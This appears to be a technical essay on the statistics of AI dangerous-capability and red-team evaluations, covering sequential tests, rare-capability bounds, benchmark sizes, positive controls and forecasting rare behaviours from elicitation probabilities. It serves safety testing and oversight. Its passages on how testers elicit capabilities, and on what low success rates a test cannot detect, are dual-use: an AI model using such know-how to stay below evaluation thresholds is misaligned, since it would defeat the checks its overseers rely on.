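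Past results could help set the prior if there were enough of them. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studied models that score inputs such as prompts as harmful or harmless, and set a limit on the fraction of accepted inputs that are harmful. Simple ways of choosing the score cutoff, such as trusting the scores as probabilities, exceeded the limit in about half of the settings. A method that tested the cutoffs on between 250 and about 1,050 labelled examples per dataset exceeded it in 7.8%. Nobody has hundreds of frontier models known to be dangerous or safe, so the prior odds for a new model remain largely a matter of judgement.

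Their limit is also weaker than the expected-cost rule, because it applies to the average accepted item. If a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, about 0.1% of the models that the 175-trial design clears are dangerous, but the share rises to about 0.9% among those that pass with exactly 6 successes. A regulator who caps only the average may therefore clear borderline models that would be too risky individually.

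### Very large losses, costly false alarms and the developer's interest

The rule needs a finite L, even for a miss that could end civilisation, which some people would call infinitely bad. If L were infinite, 1/L would be zero and no number of failures could clear any model for release, not even GPT-2, because no test can show that the risk is exactly zero. Flagging a model also leaves some risk, because somebody might steal it, so both choices would have an infinite expected loss and the rule could not compare them.

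A very large but finite L causes much less trouble. At L = 1 billion and even prior odds, the running example needs 244 straight failures. But the testers would then need to be almost certain of their assumptions about the trials, and running more trials can't give them that certainty. For harms this large, much of the case for release has to come from something other than a count of failures.

False alarms can also lead to deaths, since a delayed model might have sped up the search for a drug or helped a hospital defend its network. People who want caution can't reasonably count every death that a miss might cause but only the lost sales from a false alarm. Including the harms of delay raises the cost of a false alarm, which lowers L. If the benefits of release are large enough, L could even fall below 1, and the rule would then favor release.

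Lost credibility is harder to include in the calculation above, which treats every false alarm as equally harmful. When dangerous models are rare, most flagged models are safe, and developers who see this may stop taking flags seriously. The tenth false alarm may then do more damage than the first. An institute that tests many models would have to estimate L for its whole programme, including the chance that people ignore a correct warning.

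The developer's L may be far too low. Suppose L is 1,000 for society, and the developer bears the full cost of a false alarm but only 1% of the cost of a miss. The developer's L is then 10. From even prior odds, it would clear a model after 28 straight failures, while society would want 82. Making developers liable for a tenth of the harm would raise their L to 100 and the required number of failures to 55. Kaur argues that better methods can't remove this conflict of interest and that independent evaluators are needed. A regulator could also set L and leave the testing to the developer, but the developer would still have an incentive to choose favorable assumptions.

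### Costs that change after the results are in

People can change their plans after seeing the results. Suppose a developer intends to give a model to a few customers, gets a clean evaluation, and decides to publish the weights instead. A miss would now do much more harm than it would have when the tester set m, because nobody can recall published weights.

In classical testing, the tester has to fix the cap on errors before seeing the data. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Health officials are testing a vaccine, and the null hypothesis is that it doesn't work. They will accept an average loss of 1 unit if the null is true. If the vaccine is useless, the loss would be 20 units for vaccinating everyone over 60, 100 for everyone over 40, and 500 for the whole population. The officials calculate a p-value, the probability of evidence at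 least this strong against the null if the null is true, and choose the most drastic option for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1.

If the vaccine is useless, they vaccinate the over-60s with probability 4%, the over-40s with probability 0.8% and everyone with probability 0.2%. The average loss is 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6 units, well over the limit. The same happens if someone proposes the more drastic options only after seeing a small p-value. With more options, the average loss can grow without bound. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) warns that ordinary p-values can also inflate errors without bound when people choose the error level after seeing the data.

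Grünwald replaces the p-value with an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. When the null is "dangerous", one e-value is the probability of the data if the model is safe divided by their probability if it is dangerous, which is 1 divided by the likelihood ratio. The tester may clear the model only if the cost of a miss is at most the e-value times the tolerated average loss. If the model is dangerous, the loss is then at most the e-value times this limit, and because the e-value averages at most 1, the average loss stays within the limit. This holds however people set the cost of a miss, even if they set it after seeing the data.

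The tester still has to fix the tolerated loss independently of the data. Grünwald suggests using the cost of doing nothing when one should have acted. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that is the cost of a false alarm, and the condition becomes a likelihood ratio of at most 1/L. This is the expected-cost rule with even prior odds, so the figures of 55, 82 and 136 failures have a justification that needs no prior. But the expected-cost rule minimises the average loss for someone who believes the prior, whereas Grünwald's rule ensures that, if the model is dangerous, the average loss from misses is at most the cost of one false alarm.

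This flexibility requires extra trials. A tester who fixes a 0.1% cap in advance can clear a model after 66 straight failures, while a tester using the e-value needs 82 for the same cap.

A tester who is willing to use a prior can recalculate with the new costs. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, prove that the Bayes rule still minimises expected loss when someone chooses the costs after seeing the data. But the rule gives no guarantee on errors for people who reject the prior. Chugg and colleagues also acknowledge that it is reasonable to be sceptical about replacing a cap on the probability of an error with a cap on average loss.

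Researchers also disagree about what a guarantee should mean when the error level depends on the data. One proposal is to keep the overall error rate below the average of the levels that testers report. Suppose an institute reports a miss rate of 0.1% for half of its evaluations and 10% for the rest. If the first half actually miss 10% of dangerous models and the second half miss none, the overall rate is 5%, just under the reported average of 5.05%. The institute would meet the standard, even though the first half miss dangerous models a hundred times as often as it reported.

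In *Axioms for validity*, Koning (2026) defends the criterion behind e-values, under which the true error rate at each reported level, divided by that level, must average at most 1. In the example the average is 50, so the institute fails. Koning calls earlier arguments for this criterion heuristic and proves that it is the only one that satisfies three conditions. Validity must depend only on how often the tester reports each decision, it must match the classical definition when the level is fixed, and choosing a level at random, without looking at the data, must not make valid tests invalid or invalid tests valid. Someone could still reject one of these conditions, but where a miss could be catastrophic, it is hard to defend a criterion that lets an institute offset false assurances at the 0.1% level with overcautious ones at 10%.

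## Wald's sequential test worked through on a capability evaluation

A tester using the 175-trial design runs nearly all of its trials even if the first 120 fail. The US Navy wasted trials in a similar way during the Second World War, when it compared two shell designs by firing them in pairs, perhaps a thousand times. According to QuantEcon, Captain Garret Schuyler complained to the statistician Allen Wallis that a seasoned officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes inspectors who were already stopping tests early when a batch looked clearly good or bad, and the Navy wanted to know whether this was justified.

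Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman worked on the problem, then took it to Abraham Wald. According to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), Wald at first expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones, but he phoned a day later to say that they were more powerful and that he could explain how to make them. He set out the theory for the government in 1943 and for the public in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

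### Scoring a run of trials

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the tester updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it is high enough or low enough. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. In the running example, the score starts at zero and changes as follows:

- a success adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.609
- a failure adds ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085

The tester declares the capability present when the score reaches ln((1 − m)/f) = 2.30, and absent when it falls to ln(m/(1 − f)) = −6.80. While the score is between these boundaries, the tester runs another trial.

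Eighty straight failures bring the score to −6.81 and clear the model. One success along the way would flag the model in the 66-trial design, but here the tester just needs 19 more failures to clear it. Two successes within the first 12 trials flag the model.

The whole rule fits in a small table, which a tester could print before the first trial.

| Successes so far | Flag if the latest came by trial | Clear at trial |
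|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 80 |
| 1 | never | 100 |
| 2 | 12 | 120 |
| 3 | 32 | 140 |
| 4 | 52 | 160 |
| 5 | 72 | 180 |

Two successes in the first 12 trials are stronger evidence for holding back a product than they may seem, because only 2.3% of safe models succeed at least twice in that many trials, compared with 34% of dangerous ones.

### Where the boundaries come from

Write A for the likelihood ratio at which the tester flags the model and B for the ratio at which the tester clears it. Every sequence of results that ends in a flag is at least A times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Adding up all these sequences gives

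1 − miss rate ≥ A × false-alarm rate.

Every sequence that ends in clearance is at most B times as probable from a dangerous model, so

miss rate ≤ B × (1 − false-alarm rate).

Wald treated both inequalities as equations. With the target rates, they give A = (1 − m)/f = 9.99 and B = m/(1 − f) = 1/900. The scores of 2.30 and −6.80 are the natural logarithms of A and B.

The argument doesn't depend on how many trials the tester has run, so checking after every trial does no harm here, whereas a single extra look at a 40-trial test nearly doubled a dangerous model's chance of passing. The argument does assume that every run ends eventually. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, proves that the chance of still being undecided shrinks at least geometrically as the number of trials grows.

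The boundaries are approximate because a run rarely ends exactly on one. A success moves the score by 1.609, so a run that ends in an alarm usually finishes some way past 2.30, which statisticians call overshoot. One can calculate the exact error rates by tracking the probability of each success count among the undecided runs after each trial. In the running example, the true false-alarm rate is 5.9% rather than 10%, and the true miss rate is 0.102% rather than 0.1%.

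So the test's false-alarm rate is lower than it needs to be, and its miss rate is very slightly too high. Wald knew his boundaries were approximate and argued that they could not appreciably increase either error rate. In a simulation by QuantEcon with target error rates of 5% and 10%, the actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%.

Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's boundaries don't guarantee either cap on its own. The boundaries do guarantee that the two error rates add up to no more than m + f. But when m is 0.1% and f is 10%, the miss rate could be far above its cap while the sum stays within 10.1%. A second bound is more useful here because it limits the miss rate itself to m/(1 − f), or 0.111%.

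A tester who has promised a miss rate of at most 0.1% can guarantee it by moving the boundaries to likelihood ratios of 1/f and m. Clearance then takes 82 straight failures, as with the e-value in the previous section. This adds about two trials to the average evaluation of a safe model and lowers the miss rate to 0.09%, so there is little reason not to do it. Fischer and Ramdas also recover some of the evidence lost to overshoot by scaling up each step's evidence as much as the error guarantee allows, given that anything past the boundary doesn't count. The resulting test never stops later than the one with the stricter boundaries.

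Another advantage of the stricter boundary is that its cap on misses doesn't require independent trials. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on certifying changes to AI agents, uses a test of Wald's type and separates the guarantees that need independence from those that don't. In a capability evaluation, the cap on misses holds as long as a dangerous model has at least a 10% chance of success in every trial, whatever happened in earlier trials. The false-alarm rate and the expected length of the test depend on stronger assumptions.

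Someone who uses the expected-cost rule can also rely on the verdict if someone else set the boundaries. The tester clears a model only at a likelihood ratio of 1/900 or less and flags it only at 9.99 or more, so either verdict is right for anyone whose L × prior odds is between 0.1 and 900. In the 175-trial design, the range was 21 to 114. People relying on the verdict don't need to know when or why the tester stopped, because the stopping rule cancels out of the likelihood ratio, as Parmigiani (2012) explains in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*.

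### How many trials it takes

The length of a sequential test varies from run to run, but its average can be calculated using Wald's identity. The average final score equals the average number of trials multiplied by the average change in score per trial. This holds even though the tester uses the scores to decide when to stop, because the decision to run, say, the fiftieth trial depends only on the first forty-nine and so doesn't affect the distribution of the fiftieth result.

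For a safe model, the score changes by an average of 0.02 × 1.609 − 0.98 × 0.085 = −0.0513 per trial. If runs end exactly on a boundary and the error rates match their targets, 90% of safe models finish at −6.80 and 10% at 2.30, for an average of −5.89. Dividing −5.89 by −0.0513 gives an average of about 115 trials. For a dangerous model, the average change is 0.0843 per trial and the average final score is 2.29, which gives about 27 trials.

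These figures ignore overshoot. The exact averages are 122 trials for a safe model and 34 for a dangerous one. Tests of safe models run longer than approximated mainly because fewer of them end early in a false alarm. Tests of dangerous models run longer because the typical run ends at a score of about 2.9 rather than 2.30.

The sequential test needs 30% fewer trials than the fixed 175 for a safe model and about 80% fewer for a dangerous one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who apply the SPRT to claims that a capability is absent, report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. The 30% reduction in the running example is a little smaller but consistent with their result, since the reduction depends on the two success rates, the error caps and how far the model's true success rate is below the safe rate. A model that never succeeds needs 80 trials, or 54% fewer than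 175.

If a model never succeeds, the fixed 66-trial design clears it 14 trials sooner than the SPRT does, but only because that design flags any model that succeeds even once.

At $10 a trial, running 53 fewer trials saves $530, which hardly matters to an AI developer. Time matters more, and the sequential test can take longer because the tester has to see one result before starting the next trial, while a fixed design allows all 175 to run at once. Running trials in batches mostly solves this. If the tester runs 20 trials in parallel and checks the score after each batch, clearances come no later than with trial-by-trial checks, because with up to eight successes they all fall on multiples of 20. Only alarms have to wait for the end of a batch. The bounds on the error rates still hold, since their derivation doesn't depend on how often the tester checks. Each check takes almost no effort.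 *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) mentions some computing overhead from repeated checks in model evaluation, but the trials saved often outweigh it.

### Why no other test is shorter at both rates

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that an SPRT needs no more trials on average than any other test that has a finite average length and whose miss rate and false-alarm rate are both no higher than the SPRT's. This holds whether the model is dangerous or safe.

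The theorem shows that a tester cannot clear safe models faster than the SPRT does by taking longer over dangerous ones. But it compares only tests with the SPRT's actual error rates, here 0.102% for misses and 5.9% for false alarms. A tester who accepts 10% false alarms could use a different pair of boundaries and finish sooner.

The proof uses a related problem in which trials, misses and false alarms all cost money. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) gave explicit solutions for a choice between two actions when every trial costs the same. After any number of trials, the best next step depends only on the current probability that the model is dangerous. If that probability is close to 0 or 1, another trial is unlikely to change the verdict and isn't worth its cost, but it may be worth it if the probability is somewhere in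 the middle. The cheapest rule is therefore to continue as long as the probability lies between two fixed limits. For a given prior, this means continuing as long as the likelihood ratio lies between two fixed values, which is an SPRT.

To get from there to the theorem, one shows that for any SPRT and any prior, losses can be assigned to errors and observations so that the SPRT has the smallest expected loss. Suppose a rival rule made no more errors and had a shorter average length, weighting safe and dangerous models by the prior. Its expected loss would then be smaller than the SPRT's, which is a contradiction. Since this holds for every prior, including those that make nearly all models safe or nearly all dangerous, the rival can't have a shorter average length for either kind of model. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, found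 a circular step in the original argument and supplied a way around it. The argument had relied on the rule with the smallest expected loss being certain to stop, before proving that it was.

The cost of a trial also affects how much evidence a tester should want. In the invented example from the previous section, a miss costs $10 billion and a false alarm $100 million. With even prior odds, a tester who must decide immediately can clear the model after 55 straight failures. But lowering the clearance boundary by one unit adds only about 19.5 trials to the evaluation of a safe model, which costs $195 at $10 per trial. The tester should keep lowering the boundary until the miss probability multiplied by $10 billion falls to about $195. This happens at a probability of about 2 in 100 million, which takes 209 straight failures. If release delays raise the cost of a trial to $10,000, the tester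 should still require 128 straight failures.

A cap of 0.1% is therefore hard to defend on cost grounds when trials are cheap and misses are very expensive. But the calculation assumes that the success rates are correct and the trials are independent, and nobody can be sure of those assumptions to within 2 in 100 million. In practice, running fewer trials will rarely be the right way to save money.

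### What a rarer miss costs

Each tenfold reduction in m lowers the clearance boundary, ln(m/(1 − f)), by 2.30, but the alarm boundary, ln((1 − m)/f), barely moves because 1 − m is already close to 1. The table uses Wald's approximation and keeps f at 10%.

| Tolerated misses (m) | Straight failures to clear | Average trials, safe model | Average trials, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 34 | 21 |
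| 1% | 53 | 75 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 115 | 27 |
| 0.01% | 107 | 155 | 27 |

Making misses ten times rarer adds about 40 trials to the average evaluation of a safe model and almost none for a dangerous one. The increase for a safe model is larger than the 27 extra failures needed to clear a model that never succeeds, because a safe model occasionally succeeds and each success must be offset by more failures.

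How much lowering m lengthens testing overall depends on which models the institute tests. If most of them are safe, nearly every evaluation gets longer. By contrast, lowering f from 10% to 1% adds more trials for a dangerous model (about 27) than for a safe one (about 17).

The same arithmetic applies when a tester checks several capabilities at once. Suppose an institute tests a model for ten capabilities and wants at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly declaring any of them absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two standard corrections for this. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error equally among the tests, so each capability gets an m of 0.01%. Evaluating a safe model then takes about 40 more trials per capability, or about 400 more in total, which would cost $4,000 at AISI's average price. This is cheap compared with most ways of making an evaluation more trustworthy.

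### When the success rate lies in between

Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem covers only models that succeed in exactly 2% or exactly 10% of trials. A real model can have any success rate, and rates between those two are the most problematic.

At a success rate of 5%, the effects of successes and failures on the score almost exactly cancel on average, so the score wanders without a trend until it hits a boundary. The alarm boundary is 2.30 away and the other is 6.80 away, so the probability of reaching the farther one first is about 2.30/(2.30 + 6.80), or 25%. Overshoot makes alarms somewhat less likely, and the exact probability of reaching the farther boundary first is 30%.

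| True success rate | Cleared by the SPRT | Average trials | Cleared with 175 fixed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 122 | 94% |
| 4% | 58% | 160 | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 144 | 22% |
| 6% | 11% | 107 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 34 | 0.1% |

At success rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, the SPRT is more likely than the fixed design to clear the model. Some of its savings therefore come from less thorough testing of models that neither cap covers. This is a real drawback for a tester who would be unhappy to release a model with a 5% success rate. The remedy, as with a fixed design, is to lower the dangerous rate to 5%.

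The savings also shrink when the case is close. At 4%, the SPRT needs 160 trials on average, only 15 fewer than the fixed design. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, likewise notes that comparing two closely matched models may require almost the full benchmark.

In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test, among those that meet both caps, has the lowest average length at the success rate where it runs longest. This is called the Kiefer-Weiss problem, and its solution has no simple formula. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, solved it numerically for trials that either succeed or fail. Their method finds a test that is optimal at one chosen intermediate rate, then searches for the rate at which that test also has its greatest average length. It worked in every case they tried,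 though they doubt anyone will prove it always does.

Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT, from 1976, is an easier approximation. The tester picks an intermediate rate, say 4%, and runs two comparisons. The tester clears the model when the results are 1,000 times as probable at 4% as at 10%, and flags it when they are ten times as probable at 4% as at 2%. These boundaries guarantee both error caps. In the running example, the fastest clearance takes 108 straight failures, and an alarm takes at least four successes. No run lasts longer than 275 trials, whereas an ordinary SPRT has no limit. However, a safe model takes roughly 150 trials on average, compared with 122 under the ordinary SPRT.

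Tests of this kind require less and less confidence as the run goes on, as *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes, which should worry anyone who cares mostly about misses. The 2-SPRT above would clear a model with 11 successes in 275 trials, although that result is only about 119 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The SPRT never clears a model at a ratio below 900. The 2-SPRT's overall miss rate stays under its cap because such long runs are rare, but a regulator would have much weaker evidence for that particular model than the cap suggests.

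### Running out of trials

An SPRT can run past a tester's deadline. After 175 trials, about 15% of safe models are still undecided, as are about 31% of models with a 5% success rate. A tester with a fixed budget has to say in advance how these models will be treated.

If the tester flags models that are still undecided at the limit, the miss rate can't rise, because every run that ends in clearance would have ended that way without the limit. But more safe models are flagged. With a limit of 175 trials, the false alarm rate rises from 5.9% to 21%, well over the cap. With a limit of 220, it is 9.6% and the miss rate is 0.098%, so the test meets both caps. This version needs about 120 trials on average for a safe model, and at most 45 more than the fixed design. It is probably the best form of the test for most evaluators. *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (Novikov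 and Farkhshatov, 2022) provides formulas and free software for computing the error rates and average length of such truncated tests, so a tester can choose the limit without relying on Wald's approximations.

If the tester instead clears the undecided models, the miss rate rises from about 0.1% to 0.9%, because about 0.8% of dangerous models are undecided after 175 trials. When the release date is close, a tester might be tempted to clear a model with a score of, say, −4, which favours the model's being safe, but with a likelihood ratio of only 1/55. The tester can report that ratio with a verdict of "not cleared", and the developer can then pay for more trials if the tester planned for an extension before the first trial.

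## Rare capabilities and what a run of failures can show

In the running example, a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of trials, but some capabilities would be dangerous at far lower rates. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and people make a million attempts, about 100 will succeed. A tester who gives the same model 175 trials has a 98% chance of seeing no successes.

Such a low rate matters most where failed attempts are easy to repeat. Someone who asks a model for code that breaks into a program can run each version and keep the one that works, so 10,000 attempts may require little more than computing time.

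Developers face the same problem with their own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, predict how often a new model will misbehave by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with it. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

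### The rule of three

A model with success rate p fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or when p is about 3/n. A model with a higher rate has less than a 5% chance of failing every trial, so a tester who sees n failures and no successes can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983.

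For small n, the exact bound is a little lower than 3/n. Ten failures, as on AISI's Cooling Tower network in April, are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. With 520 failures, the bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. To match the running example's 0.1% cap on misses, the tester replaces 3 with 6.9, because −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9.

The rule assumes the tester would notice a single success. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, it gives a bound of 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The lowest rate they could count on detecting was therefore about 0.003%, seven times the rule's bound.

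### What a clean run can certify

An upper bound on the rate is not enough to decide whether to clear the model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur asks how far a clean run, one with no harmful outputs, can shift the odds between a dangerous rate and a safe one. Kaur usually sets the safe rate at half the dangerous rate.

The paper's central concept is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change those odds within a fixed testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings, and a clean run reaches the one for safety. If p is the dangerous rate, n failures multiply the odds of danger by ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np/2). With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 0.1%, this factor is 0.77, which would lower a tester's probability of danger from 50% to 44%.

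Kaur's two theorems come from solving this formula for p. Suppose the tester can run at most N trials and wants to multiply the odds of danger by some factor τ or less. The boundary is then at a rate of about 2 × ln(1/τ)/N. N failures are enough if the rate is above this boundary but not if it is below, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 trials, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 for halving the odds and 9 in 100,000 for dividing them by 100.

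The table shows how many failures, with no successes, a tester needs. The last column also follows from the expected-cost rule with L = 100 and even prior odds.

| Dangerous rate | Misses below 5% | Odds of danger divided by 10 | Odds of danger divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

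At AISI's average of $10 per hacking trial, 92,097 trials would cost about $920,000. Short questions to a chatbot cost far less.

These figures understate what a tester should plan for, because a safe model will often succeed at least once during the run. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of trials, which counts as safe in the first row, has a 1% chance of failing 915 times in a row. The other 99% of the time, the tester has to flag a safe model or run more trials. If safe models practically never succeed, this problem disappears and the figures in the last two columns fall by about half.

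The theorems assume roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as harmful raises the rate being measured and can make a category testable again. Relabelling or averaging the same scores adds no evidence.

### When one harmful output outweighs a clean run

Kaur also calculates the dangerous rate at which a clean run and a run with exactly one harmful output are equally strong evidence. When the safe rate is half the dangerous rate, this is about 0.69/n for n prompts, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below it, a run with one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean run.

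| Dangerous rate | Clean run of 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Odds of danger divided by 13.7 | Divided by 6.8 |
| 0.1% | Divided by 1.3 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | Divided by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.95 |

A dangerous model is twice as likely as a safe one to produce a harmful output. As the dangerous model's rate of harmful outputs falls toward zero, a run with no harmful outputs gives almost no evidence that the model being tested is safe, while a single harmful output comes close to doubling the odds that it is dangerous.

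According to Kaur, if a dangerous model's rate of harmful outputs is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a run with one harmful output. This comparison is easy to misread because both results favour safety, since a dangerous model should produce about five harmful outputs at that rate. One harmful output in 520 prompts points towards danger only if the dangerous rate is below about 0.27%.

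All of this concerns how often a model produces harm. Whether it can produce harm at all is a separate question, and a single reproduced success nearly settles it. Kaur warns against comparing the evidence for the two questions, because the comparison makes clean runs look like weaker evidence than they are.

### Eight benchmarks measured against the boundary

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites, from XSTest with 250 prompts to SafetyBench with 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of a miss below 5% when the dangerous rate is 1%, but none is large enough when the rate is 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% rate would produce no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT's 313 requests 73% of the time.

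The suites are worse at showing that a new model is safer than an old one. If the old model produces harm in 1% of cases and the new one in 0.5%, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the difference, and even SafetyBench has only a 59% chance. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit measures only whether the suites are big enough. Kaur took the harm rates from published estimates and assumed the same ones for every suite. The smallest and largest suites don't count harmful outputs. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur acknowledges both points and says that the exact percentages depend on the assumed rates. The arithmetic alone supports the broad finding that hundreds of prompts are enough at 1% and far too few at 0.01%.

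However large the test, a clean run bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in it. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, though, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers write.

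### From harmful outputs to capabilities

Kaur studies harmful outputs, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The formulas apply to any independent trials with two outcomes, but the rates may differ. A chatbot may give a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests because it nearly always refuses, even though it is able to answer. Testers who use a version of the model that rarely refuses may get the answer in most trials.

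The success rate that counts as dangerous may also be higher for a capability than for harmful chatbot outputs. Millions of people send requests to a chatbot, so harmful outputs add up even at tiny rates. An attacker who pays for each long attempt on a network, and risks discovery every time, may only get a few dozen tries. A 1% success rate might then be a sensible boundary, and a few hundred trials could support a verdict. Kaur doesn't assert that any particular weapons capability lies below the boundary. Anyone who says testing can't rule out a capability therefore has to argue that very low success rates would be dangerous for it.

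### Why stopping early saves little

A sequential test also needs a large number of trials. Suppose the dangerous rate is 0.01% and the safe rate 0.002%, the same five-to-one ratio as in the running example, with m and f unchanged. Each failure lowers the SPRT score by only 0.00008. Clearing the model takes about 85,000 failures if it never succeeds, and about 20,000 more for each success.

For a safe model, the sequential test takes roughly 130,000 trials on average, compared with about 181,000 in a fixed design. That is still a reduction of nearly 30%, as in the running example, but the evaluation is about a thousand times as long. The reduction is much larger for dangerous models, because their successes push the score up quickly and trigger an alarm after about 36,000 trials on average.

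No other stopping rule based on counts of successes and failures would help much. Even in the most informative case, where safe models never succeed, each failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 0.9999. Dividing those odds by 1,000 therefore takes at least 69,000 failures, regardless of when the tester checks the results.

### More informative trials and positive controls

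A tester can instead try to make each failure stronger evidence of safety. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probabilities that a testing procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and against a safe one. Suppose an expert's whole campaign of prompting succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign divides the odds of danger by 9, and three divide them by 729. With a fixed set of prompts that elicits harm from a dangerous model 0.1% of the time, the tester would need about 4,400 failures to match one failed campaign.

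If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but also appears to succeed against 85% of safe ones, one failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by only 1.5. The tester also has to count campaigns rather than prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

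Testers can measure how well a procedure detects the capability by running it on a positive control, a model known to have it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. Without that number, readers can't tell how strongly a failure on the new model suggests that it lacks the capability.

The control, a model that has the capability, needs repeated trials too. If ten out of ten campaigns succeed on it, the true success rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. At that rate, and with a 10% success rate against safe models, a failed campaign would divide the odds of danger by about 3.5, rather than the 9 that a 90% rate would give. Testers also need a model that lacks the capability, to measure how often the procedure wrongly finds it.

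Better procedures help most when the success rate is low because of poor prompts. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts even with the best prompts and tools, a campaign needs about 23,000 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Kaur considers how well adaptive search can find rare harms to be the most important question the theorems leave open.

Splitting a long task into stages can also make failures more informative. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who divided a task into four milestones and started a Gemini model ten times from a prepared state before each one. The model failed all 40 times. Forty failures at the complete task would only show, at 97.5% confidence, that the success rate is below 8.8%. Because the model must pass all four milestones in a row to complete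 the task, ten failures at each milestone lower that bound to about 1 in 16,600.

How this result applies to real use depends on what the model loses when it fails. From the 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts at individual milestones the model could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

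Both figures assume that the model is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. If one hidden factor determines whether the model passes all four, we can no longer multiply the probabilities, and most of the gain disappears. The model might also find a route that skips a milestone, and earlier research found that milestone-based estimates can be too low.

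### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Besides recording whether a prompt succeeds or fails, testers can measure its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that fails in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Because a language model assigns a probability to each next word, a tester can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it.

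Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The method predicts how high these will be in a much larger set of prompts:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p for each prompt in a set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
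4. Extend the line to a smaller fraction, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, predicts this straight line for the upper tails of many distributions. In an invented example, the line gives a success probability p of 1 in a million for the prompt at the top 1% and 1 in 10,000 for the prompt at the top 0.1%. The value of −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and will fall by another third for each further factor of ten in rarity. The best of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%.

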